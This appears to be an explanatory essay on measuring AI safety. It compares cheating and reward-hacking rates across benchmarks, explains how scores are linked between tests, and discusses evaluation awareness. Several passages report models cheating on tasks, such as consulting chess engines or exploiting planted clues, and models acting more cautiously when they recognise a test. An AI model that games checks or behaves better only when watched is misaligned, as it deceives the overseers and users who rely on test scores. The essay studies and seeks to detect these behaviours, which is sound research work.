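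The gaps between tests are much bigger. GPT-5.4's 56.5% is 13 of only 23 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. Even the bottom of that range, 36%, is twice the top of the range from AISI's test. GPT-6 Astra's results on CheatBench and the tracker are at least 42 points apart.

Chance matters more when comparing models within the tracker. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which includes the scores of much of the leading group.

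### What an explicit rule does

GPT-6 Astra's results may be so far apart because it responds strongly to being told the rules. Phan and colleagues reran CheatBench on four models with one of two reminders at the end of each prompt:

| Model | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 16.3% | 13.1% |
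| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 79.6% | 58.9% |

Either reminder reverses the order of the first three models. (This comparison uses only the chess half of the board-games category, so some figures differ slightly from the main results.) In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, suggested that instructions such as "do your own work" can often keep cheating under control because developers have trained models to follow instructions almost to a fault.

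"Cheating" therefore covers at least two tendencies: ignoring a norm that a person would infer from the situation, and breaking a stated rule. CheatBench mostly measures the first. AISI's tasks come with stated limits, so its rates are closer to a measure of the second. If Gray Swan's scenarios also come with plainly stated limits, Astra's low rate there is unsurprising. Someone choosing a model would need to know whether its users will spell out the rules.

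Kouremetis and colleagues saw the same effect on Cybench. They gave agents no instruction, then a standard one to solve the task legitimately, then a severe one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Across all models, the share of tasks with an attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% and then 8.5%, but individual models did not all follow this pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65.2% to 8.7% to 0%, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 30.4% to 69.6% and then fell to 0%. With the same tasks, tools and judges, Opus 4.8 therefore tried to cheat on about twice as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash with no instruction and an eighth as many with the standard one, while neither tried to cheat with the severe one. GPT-5.4 fell from 56.5% to 30.4% and then 8.7%, so its 14.1% in AISI's test lies between its results with the standard and severe instructions.

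Even a sentence in the prompt that doesn't mention cheating can affect the results. In a chess test by another researcher, the prompt gave the aim as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed the aim to measuring its chess ability "with other players". Over twenty games each, GPT-6 Astra's rate of consulting a chess engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to 0%. No agent can beat a top engine by its own play, so under the first wording an agent might reasonably conclude that it was supposed to use one. Whether those games show cheating or a misunderstanding depends on how cheating is defined.

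The software around a model, its harness, can affect how often it cheats as much as the prompt does. Phan and colleagues ran six models in their developers' harnesses and in a general-purpose one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated least of the six when each model ran in its developer's harness (41.6%) and most in the general-purpose one (96.6%). GPT-6 Astra's rate changed little, from 51.7% to 49.2%.

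Results agree more when the tests closely resemble each other. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a study of older models, got baseline results roughly in line with those of a chess test by the research group Palisade. In Palisade's test, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88% of games, a version of o1-preview in 36%, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 in none. But when the study's prompt told the models to succeed at all costs, Claude 3.7 cheated too, and only Claude 3.5 didn't.

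### CheatBench against its own first release

CheatBench's first published figures don't match its later ones. On 22 September 2026, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* reported cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* includes Muse Spark 1.3 among the tested models, so that model must have scored at least 48.2%. In October, IT Brew reported 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, as does the CheatBench paper.

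Muse Spark therefore improved by at least 9 points, although the model and its harness, Muse Code, kept their names. Astra dropped from first place to fourth, although its score fell by less than a point, to 47.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 entered the ranking ahead of Astra, with 11%, and Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 both overtook it.

The paper has no list of changes, but its overall score is an average of ten categories, so a 9-point fall requires the category scores to fall by more than 90 points in total. One category could account for all of that. A small change in that category's set-up might be enough, since Muse Spark never took the bait in the drawing competition in Meta's harness but always took it in the general one.

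Fable 5.1's board game results suggest that the test items changed as well. Its cheating rate in those games was 5% in the September reports and is 2% in the paper. One cheat in 20 games is 5%, and one in 40 is 2.5%, so adding 20 games in which it played fairly would account for the drop, even if Fable had become no more honest.

Models didn't all face the same items, even in the paper's main results. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 each got twenty jigsaw puzzles, in which they had to count the pieces by eye, and the other six models got ten. Fable had an hour for each puzzle, while most others had half an hour. These differences may not matter much, but they mean that Opus 5.5's 11% and Muse Spark's 39% come from slightly different tests. Artificial Analysis announced what it had changed when it revised AA-Omniscience. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether Muse Spark's score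 changed because the model changed or because CheatBench did.

The average also hides differences between types of task. GPT-6 Sol scores 72% overall but 0% in software engineering, while Muse Spark scores 39% overall but 50% there. A company choosing between them for a coding agent would pick the wrong one if it relied on the overall score.

### One set of runs, several rates

Kouremetis and colleagues cite two earlier audits of Cybench that found little cheating. One, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it in about 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The researchers' own headline figure is 37.1%. They attribute the difference partly to counting more kinds of behaviour and partly to testing models without an instruction against cheating, an instruction that other evaluations may include by default.

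The denominators differ too. Without an instruction, the 22 models made 506 runs and passed 210, of which 78 involved cheating. That gives at least three defensible rates:

- 37.1% of passes involved cheating (78 of 210).
- 15.4% of all runs were passes that involved cheating (78 of 506).
- 33.0% of all runs included an attempt to cheat, whether or not the model passed.

The share of passes that involved cheating is the right figure for judging how far to trust a benchmark score, while the share of runs with an attempt to cheat is a better measure of how the model behaves. The two figures can rank models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted to cheat on more tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 (52.2% against 43.5%), but only one of its three passes involved cheating, compared with eight of Opus 4.7's nineteen.

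Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: extra tests that the agent never sees, a language-model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder, and the evaluation group METR notes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it is surprisingly unclear what should count as cheating.

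Definitions may even affect whether cheating seems to be getting worse. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its cheating rate. On CheatBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer agents on the same tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues and partly because they took the bait less often once they had found it. CheatBench's score therefore depends on skill at exploring files as well as on willingness to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the evidence as mixed on whether cheating is getting worse.

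### Eleven hours or 270

How an evaluator treats cheating can also change a score that isn't meant to measure cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. For GPT-5.4, counting them as successes had only about doubled the estimate.

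The jump is so large because of how the horizon is calculated. Suppose a model passes 60% of the longest tasks in a test, and half of those passes involve cheating. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate on the longest tasks is 30%, and the 50% point lies among the shorter tasks, where the evaluator has data. If they count as successes, the rate is still 60% on the longest tasks, so the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond every task in the test to find the 50% point. A small difference in the curve's slope can then add hundreds of hours.

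Forkast reports that METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. Those models included GPT-5.4, which cheated slightly more often than Sol in AISI's test. The two evaluators therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders, though the difference in AISI's results is small enough to be due to chance.

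## Can a score on one test be converted into a score on another?

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs and on 56.5% of the Cybench tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. A reliable table for converting one rate into the other would let a buyer compare a model given only the first test with one given only the second. Exam boards have published such tables for decades. They call any method of translating scores between tests *linking*, and they are strict about what each kind of link allows people to conclude.

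### When two exams are interchangeable

The strictest kind of link is *equating*, which lets people use a score from one test in place of a score from the other for any purpose. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set five requirements for it:

- Both tests measure the same property.
- Both tests are equally reliable, meaning that chance affects their scores to the same degree.
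- The conversion is symmetric, so if 50 on test X becomes 85 on test Y, then 85 on Y becomes 50 on X.
- Nobody has a reason to prefer one test to the other, whatever their ability.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers the examiners use to calculate it.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter by Moses (2025), adds that people must take both tests under the same conditions, with the same instructions, timing and scoring. Running CheatBench once with a "Don't cheat!" reminder and once without it would fail that requirement.

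*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical comment on this list, calls equal reliability more a convenience than a requirement. But unequal reliability can give test-takers a reason to prefer one test. Suppose a regulator accepts a score of 80 on either of two tests, and a model's true level is 75 on both. If chance typically moves scores on the first test by 2 points, the model passes less than 1% of the time. If chance typically moves scores on the second by 10 points, the model passes 31% of the time, so its developer would choose the second test.

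Moses describes the requirements as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full. Exam boards come close to meeting them because they write each version of an exam to the same specification, so the conversion only has to correct for small differences in difficulty. Among AI tests, the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience also come close, since models get almost the same scores on both without any conversion.

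Examiners use weaker links for tests with different content, and these links don't make the tests interchangeable. A *concordance* matches scores that rank equally high within some group of people. Published tables do this for the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance exams. A *prediction* is the best guess at someone's score on one test, given their score on the other.

### A conversion that depends on the group

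The simplest concordance lines up the averages and spreads (standard deviations) of the two tests:

score on Y = mean of Y + (score on X − mean of X) × (spread of Y ÷ spread of X)

Suppose that across all models, test X has a mean of 40 and a spread of 10, and test Y has a mean of 70 and a spread of 15. A model that scores 50 on X is one spread above the mean, so its converted score is one spread above the mean on Y, or 70 + 15 = 85.

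Now suppose an evaluator repeats the calculation with only one developer's models. The spreads are the same, but the means are 45 on X and 65 on Y. A score of 50 on X is now half a spread above average and converts to 65 + 5 × 1.5 = 72.5 on Y. If a regulator required 80 on Y, a model that scored 50 on X would pass under the first conversion and fail under the second.

Both calculations are correct. This developer's models do better than average on X and worse than average on Y, so the relation between the two tests depends on who built the model. The tests are therefore not interchangeable, even if they correlate well.

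The SAT and ACT have the same problem. Moses reports that a concordance between their total scores came out differently for women and men, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total. Someone who is much better at mathematics than at English does relatively better on the SAT. Linking the averaging test, which mixed honesty with skill, to a test of honesty alone would cause similar trouble.

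Dorans and Holland proposed measuring how far each group's conversion differs from the overall one, as a fraction of the spread of scores. In the example, the gap of 12.5 points is very large, at 0.83 of Y's spread. But an evaluator may have few models from any one developer. With four models and a correlation of 0.65 between the tests, chance could plausibly produce a gap of up to about 12.5 points.

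### How much a correlation leaves open

A prediction multiplies the last term of the formula above by r, the correlation between the two tests. If r is 0.65, the best guess for a model with 50 on X is about 80 on Y, not 85, because part of its good result on X probably won't carry over to Y. Predictions aren't symmetric, so the best guess for a model with 80 on Y is about 44 on X, not 50.

Even the best linear prediction misses by a typical amount of √(1 − r²) spreads. A concordance misses by √(2 × (1 − r)) spreads, which is always at least as much. These are the results for three correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found:

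| What correlates | r | Typical error of a prediction | Typical error of a concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

An evaluator who ignored the first test and guessed the average every time would get an error of 1.00. A concordance has a larger error than that whenever the correlation between the two tests is below 0.5. People can still calculate one, and Moses notes that they could even line up two lists of random numbers.

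Moses also reports Neil Dorans's rule of thumb that a concordance should not be published unless the tests correlate at 0.866 or more. At that correlation, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench just meet this threshold, but the error is still considerable. If SORRY-Bench scores had a spread of 15 points, a prediction from HarmBench would have a 95% margin of about 13 points either way.

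Scores on some safety tests are much harder to convert. In Wang and colleagues' results, four models resisted between 31% and 35% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data. On AgentHarm, where the 18 models' safety scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.89, those four scored 0.35, 0.39, 0.78 and 0.89. A model that resists about a third of InjecAgent's attacks could therefore score almost anywhere in that range on AgentHarm.

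The correlations can also depend on which models are tested. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, their near-zero correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. An evaluator could therefore easily publish a conversion based on seven models that does not hold for another seven.

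### Shared questions and shared models

When different groups take different tests, an examiner needs something in common to link the tests, such as a set of *anchor* questions that appear in both. Suppose one group of models averages 50% on test X and another averages 50% on test Y. On the anchor questions, the first group gets 60% and the second gets 70%. The second group seems more able, so Y is probably the harder test, and 50% on Y should convert to more than 50% on X.

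This works only if the anchor questions represent both tests and relate to them in the same way in both groups. If the second group's developers had trained their models on the anchor questions, the 70% would reflect memorisation. The examiner would then overestimate Y's difficulty and convert the second group's scores too generously.

A question's properties can also change with the models that answer it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated power to separate models. A statistical method that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%.

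A stable conversion also doesn't prove that the anchor was good. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance*, a study of exams, found that an anchor with unsuitable content gave nearly the same conversion in different groups, but the conversion was still unsound.

Most safety benchmarks share no questions, so converting scores between two of them usually requires models that took both tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way and points out that they suit the job better than people do. A model can answer every question in every test, which human examinees can rarely do.

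It is difficult to get enough models with scores on both tests to work out a conversion. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two successive versions of METR's time-horizon test, using the seven models that had results on both. Doubling a model's horizon on the old version corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one, so adding or multiplying by a constant wouldn't convert old results into new ones. With only seven models, the margin of error on the 2.3 figure was wide, from just over 2 to about 2.6.

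Costa also compared six models on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, a one-point difference on MMLU corresponded to a difference of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the relation was close to one to one. Whether MMLU-Pro appears to be simply a harder version of MMLU therefore depends on the scale.

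Costa estimates that evaluators would need roughly 23 to 31 shared models to detect a 10% departure from a one-to-one relation. CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker share five.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers have taken linking furthest for capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale even if they have taken quite different tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted this formula to published results:

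expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is equivalent to a question's discrimination.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, because those models link the benchmarks to one another. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model that has taken only new benchmarks can then go on the same scale as one that has taken only old ones.

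The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as early thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water.

Readers can use the fitted numbers to convert a score on one test into a score on another. As an example, Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08.

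| Capability index | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A score of 59% on WeirdML converts to 72% on ARC-AGI, and a 20-point gap on the first test converts to a 47-point gap on the second. The formula also works for scores outside the table. A model with 70% on WeirdML would have an index of about 156 and an expected ARC-AGI score of about 90%.

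The method assumes that one number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. The fitted scale explained on average 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. The unexplained spread is still roughly half a standard deviation, and they measured the fit on the same scores they used to build the scale.

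Ho and colleagues ran a tougher check using METR's time horizons. They estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon from about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Most individual benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

The method's failures resemble the example with one developer's models. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude models did better than the scale predicted and some of Google's Gemini models did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, the reverse was true. A conversion between the two tests that suited Claude models would therefore be wrong for those Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, borderline significant dimension in the scores, which reflected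 strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and mathematics.

Combining capability tests into one index works as well as it does because the tests tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Part of that correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which Epoch AI notes differ on almost any task. A correlation of 0.73 is well below Dorans's threshold, so a typical pair of capability benchmarks wouldn't justify a concordance of its own, but the index does better by pooling many tests.

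### Why safety scores are harder to link

The average correlation among Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight safety benchmarks was 0.10. A program could still fit a single scale to them, but the result would depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their method. Five of the eight safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so a single scale built from all eight would probably measure mostly refusal.

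Scores on HarmBench, which rewards refusals, are also negatively correlated with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises them. If a model is one spread above average on HarmBench, a concordance would put it one spread above average on OR-Bench-Hard, but the best guess is about 0.7 spreads below average. The current Epoch method can't represent this relation because it allows only positive slopes. An analyst could reverse the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing counts as success. The formula would then fit better, but a model that always replies "No comment" would be at the top of the scale.

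*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that any single figure for both kinds of refusal depends on a choice about how serious a missed harmful request is compared with a wrongly refused harmless one, and on an assumption about how common harmful requests are. A hospital and the maker of a children's game might reasonably choose different values, and test data cannot show which are correct.

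Many safety tests are also saturated. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 51% adds about 0.2 index points, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds more than 3. A judge that misreads one reply in a hundred could therefore change a high-scoring model's index score substantially. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. On three of HELM Safety's four refusal datasets, the average pass rate was above 90%, so many models would have trouble qualifying.

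The relation between two tests can also change as developers train new models. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the success rate of attacks fell on xAI's standard jailbreaks but rose on StrongREJECT. Unless one of those changes is due to chance, any conversion in which a better score on one test always means a better score on the other must be wrong for at least one of the two models. A developer that trains a model to do better on one of two linked tests can make the conversion between them wrong, even if neither test changes.

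Researchers have had more success with narrower comparisons. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues placed models on a common scale within each benchmark, so models can answer different items and still get comparable ability estimates. For several benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its full score. They also built three 25-item tests, one for each factor, and kept the three separate.

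*Rating the Raters* (2026) tried to link two versions of a hate speech scale, which rates comments on several items, such as how disrespectful or dehumanising they are. It estimated the difficulty of each item once from human ratings and once from language models' ratings, then added a constant to the human scale so that one item had the same difficulty on both. If the scales had differed only in their zero point, every other item would have matched too, but two items changed rank. Relative to the other items, language models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than people did, and as dehumanising less readily. Adding a constant can't change the order of the items, so no such shift could make the scales match.

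### What a working conversion would prove

If a conversion between two honesty tests had a small error and held for every developer, a realist would take it as good evidence that both tests respond to the same property. The evidence would be stronger if researchers derived the conversion without one developer's models and it then predicted those models' scores correctly. But the study of unsuitable anchors shows that a conversion can be stable and still unsound, so a realist would also want to check that it holds with a different judge.

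An operationalist could accept the same table as a reliable relationship between the results of two procedures. Bridgman allowed procedures to share a name if they gave the same numbers, and extending this to numbers that convert exactly, as inches and centimetres do, would be a small step. He would still have objected to using the table for models unlike those researchers had tested. Operationalists have more trouble with the first requirement for equating, that both tests measure the same property, because to them "the same property" can only mean that the procedures are alike or that their results match.

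Supporters of an agreed definition would first ask whether the tests estimate the same quantity. If they do, the scores should agree without a conversion once evaluators correct for the judges' errors. If the quantities differ, a conversion predicts one from the other, and it needs a margin of error and a description of the models it applies to. Such a prediction can still save money. An evaluator could run a cheap test on every model, predict the results of an expensive one, and run the expensive test only on models whose predicted scores are too close to a regulator's limit.

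## Does a test measure the same thing when the model knows it is being tested?

Two models can get the same score on a safety test even though one is much more likely to help someone cause harm in real use. Suppose models L and M each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests in a test. Outside tests, L still refuses 95% of such requests, but M refuses only about 70%, because it recognises most tests and is more cautious in them.

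This test lacks measurement invariance. A score of 95 corresponds to more harmlessness in model L than in model M, so interpreting the score requires knowing which model it belongs to.

Say M refuses 98% of harmful requests when it takes the situation for a test and 68% when it doesn't. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Then its refusal rates are:

- in the test, 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 68% = 95%
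- in real use, 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 68% = 69.5%

If the requests are otherwise alike, the gap between the two rates is

gap = (share of tests recognised − share of real conversations mistaken for tests) × change in behaviour

M's gap is 0.85 × 30, or 25.5 points. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same has no gap. If L had the same gap as M, both scores would be too high by the same amount, and the comparison between them would still be right. A gap that differs between models distorts the comparison.

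### Three readings of the same score

For an operationalist, both scores are correct by definition, because "harmless" means refusing the requests in this test and both models refused 95 of them. On this view, how M treats its users is a different property that has to be measured separately. Bridgman's warning about untested conditions applies equally to L and M, so it is no reason for a buyer to prefer L.

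A realist calls M's score an error. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Accurate laboratory readings could still mislead anyone who wanted to know what the cars emitted on the road. A realist who thinks of harmlessness as a disposition can treat signs of a test as part of the context, like pressure, and measure how behaviour changes with them.

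If evaluators start from an agreed definition, the answer depends on what that definition covers. A refusal rate of 95% is right for both models if the definition covers only behavior under test conditions. If it covers behavior with the product's users, 95% is a good estimate for L but a bad one for M. When the definition doesn't specify which rate it means, readers may assume the score applies to users even though the evaluator measured refusals under test conditions.

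A large number of clean results doesn't solve the problem. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant. Beforehand, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it would deliberately write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes every test, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000. But this assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If a misaligned assistant never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the same 1,000 passes are worth much less:

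| Share of tests it would recognise | Chance that it is misaligned after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% |

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) extended Needham and colleagues' study of test recognition to 12 newer and older models, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. On the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5, results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

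Scores for test awareness are also hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in the earlier study, not 0.76. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. On two sets of evaluation transcripts, GPT-5.4 called at most 5% evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but over 89% when asked about its origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately, which raised some scores by up to 0.08. They also found that every model they checked was more likely to classify conversations as real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written them than if other models had. The choice of real conversations can therefore change which model looks most aware.

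Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can compare tests with its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own conversations were tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of conversations in each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of conversations with ChatGPT users. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the user conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

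If GPT-5.2 noticed tests as often on its own as it does when asked, about 94% of any change in its behaviour when it notices a test would end up as error in its scores. It probably notices less often on its own. Li and colleagues treat the rate under direct questioning as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

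Smaller models are less able to recognise tests, and some of what looks like recognition is only sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) studied 37 models whose parameters are public. The best scored 0.71 on ordinary transcripts, and 13 did no better than chance. On prompts where some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some evaluations looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.62, and one of Google's Gemma models fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Apparently, the Gemma model had learned what benchmarks look like but couldn't tell when it was being tested.

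Models seldom mention that they recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of six public models. In every model, the probe at the best layer could tell MASK prompts from real chat prompts with a score above 0.7. But a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK prompts. The correlation between how test-like the probe rated a prompt and whether the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19. The probes may partly detect format, since MASK scenarios don't read like ordinary chat. Even so, counting a model's remarks about being tested is a poor way to measure what it has noticed.

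### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues tried to measure the second half of the gap. They gave 35 public models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, either unchanged or with an added statement about the situation, and recorded how often the models complied.

| Added statement | Compliance, language-model judge | Compliance, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.9% |
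| This is a real situation | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |

These averages don't support the paper's claim that test scores overstate how safe models are in use. The models became more cautious when told about a grader, and slightly more cautious still when told that the situation was real. Either statement may make a model examine the request more carefully. A model told that a situation is real also may not treat it as real, especially if it can barely distinguish real situations from tests.

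The spread between models matters more for comparisons than the averages do. One model's compliance fell by 44 points under one of these two statements, while Qwen2 7B's rose by 30 points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. Two models with equal scores on the unchanged requests could therefore score very differently once the framing changes. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant effect with the language-model judge, but only one did with the keyword rule. An evaluator using a crude judge could easily conclude that framing makes no difference.

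A more direct method is to interfere with the model's ability to recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a 2025 news report, describes how Anthropic found internal features in that model for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but the effect on the score is the same whatever the motive. One weakness of the experiment is that a model less alert to suspicious content might behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

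*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how to study the inner workings of language models, cites similar results from tests for covert misbehaviour. In those tests, explicit reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. These results and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment are better evidence than results from rewording a test, because the researchers changed what the model was thinking about without changing the task.

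### What developers reported in late 2026

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tests OpenAI's models for misalignment before release and records how often they mention being in such a test. Forkast reports that a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 did so in 43% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%. Apollo warned that this kind of drop is ambiguous, since the newer model might be less aware or might just show it less. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, Forkast reports 41.1% at high reasoning effort. Transformer notes that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher, because it writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

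Six days after the release, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The update said readers should interpret that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. He argues that similar scores are bad news when signs of awareness have increased. The arithmetic for model M shows why he could be right. If M's successor recognised every test instead of 90% and still scored 95%, with the same 30-point change in behaviour, it would refuse only 65% of harmful requests when it didn't suspect a test, down from 68%. But his argument depends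 on the model behaving differently when it suspects a test, and OpenAI's comparison of scores doesn't measure whether it does. More signs of awareness could also mean that the model mentions tests more often without recognising more of them.

Counts of how often a model mentions being tested need a baseline, and some developers now publish one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions a test in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak evaluation, which suggests that most of the evaluations weren't obviously artificial, though such remarks are limited evidence.

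### Looking for improbable answers

An evaluator who can't observe the model in real use can still look for unusual patterns in its test answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do this with the same item response theory they used to compare benchmarks. Suppose a model of ability 0 takes two items with a discrimination of 1.5, an easy one with difficulty −2 and a hard one with difficulty 2. It should pass the easy item 95% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. It therefore has about a 91% chance of passing only the easy item and about a 0.2% chance of passing only the hard one. Both results give a score of 50%, but the second is about 400 times less likely. A *person-fit statistic* extends this calculation to a whole test, and psychologists use it to detect cheating and careless answers in human exams.

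To try the method on models, the team used 196 HarmBench items and a prompt that told each model it was being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to items that contained a certain phrase. With the alarm set at a level that 10% of 171 unaltered models would trigger, the method caught 80–100% of the selectively altered runs, depending on the wording and type of instruction.

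The alarm caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout, because those answers look like a stricter model's ordinary answers. A second check, which compares the model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of altered runs of every type.

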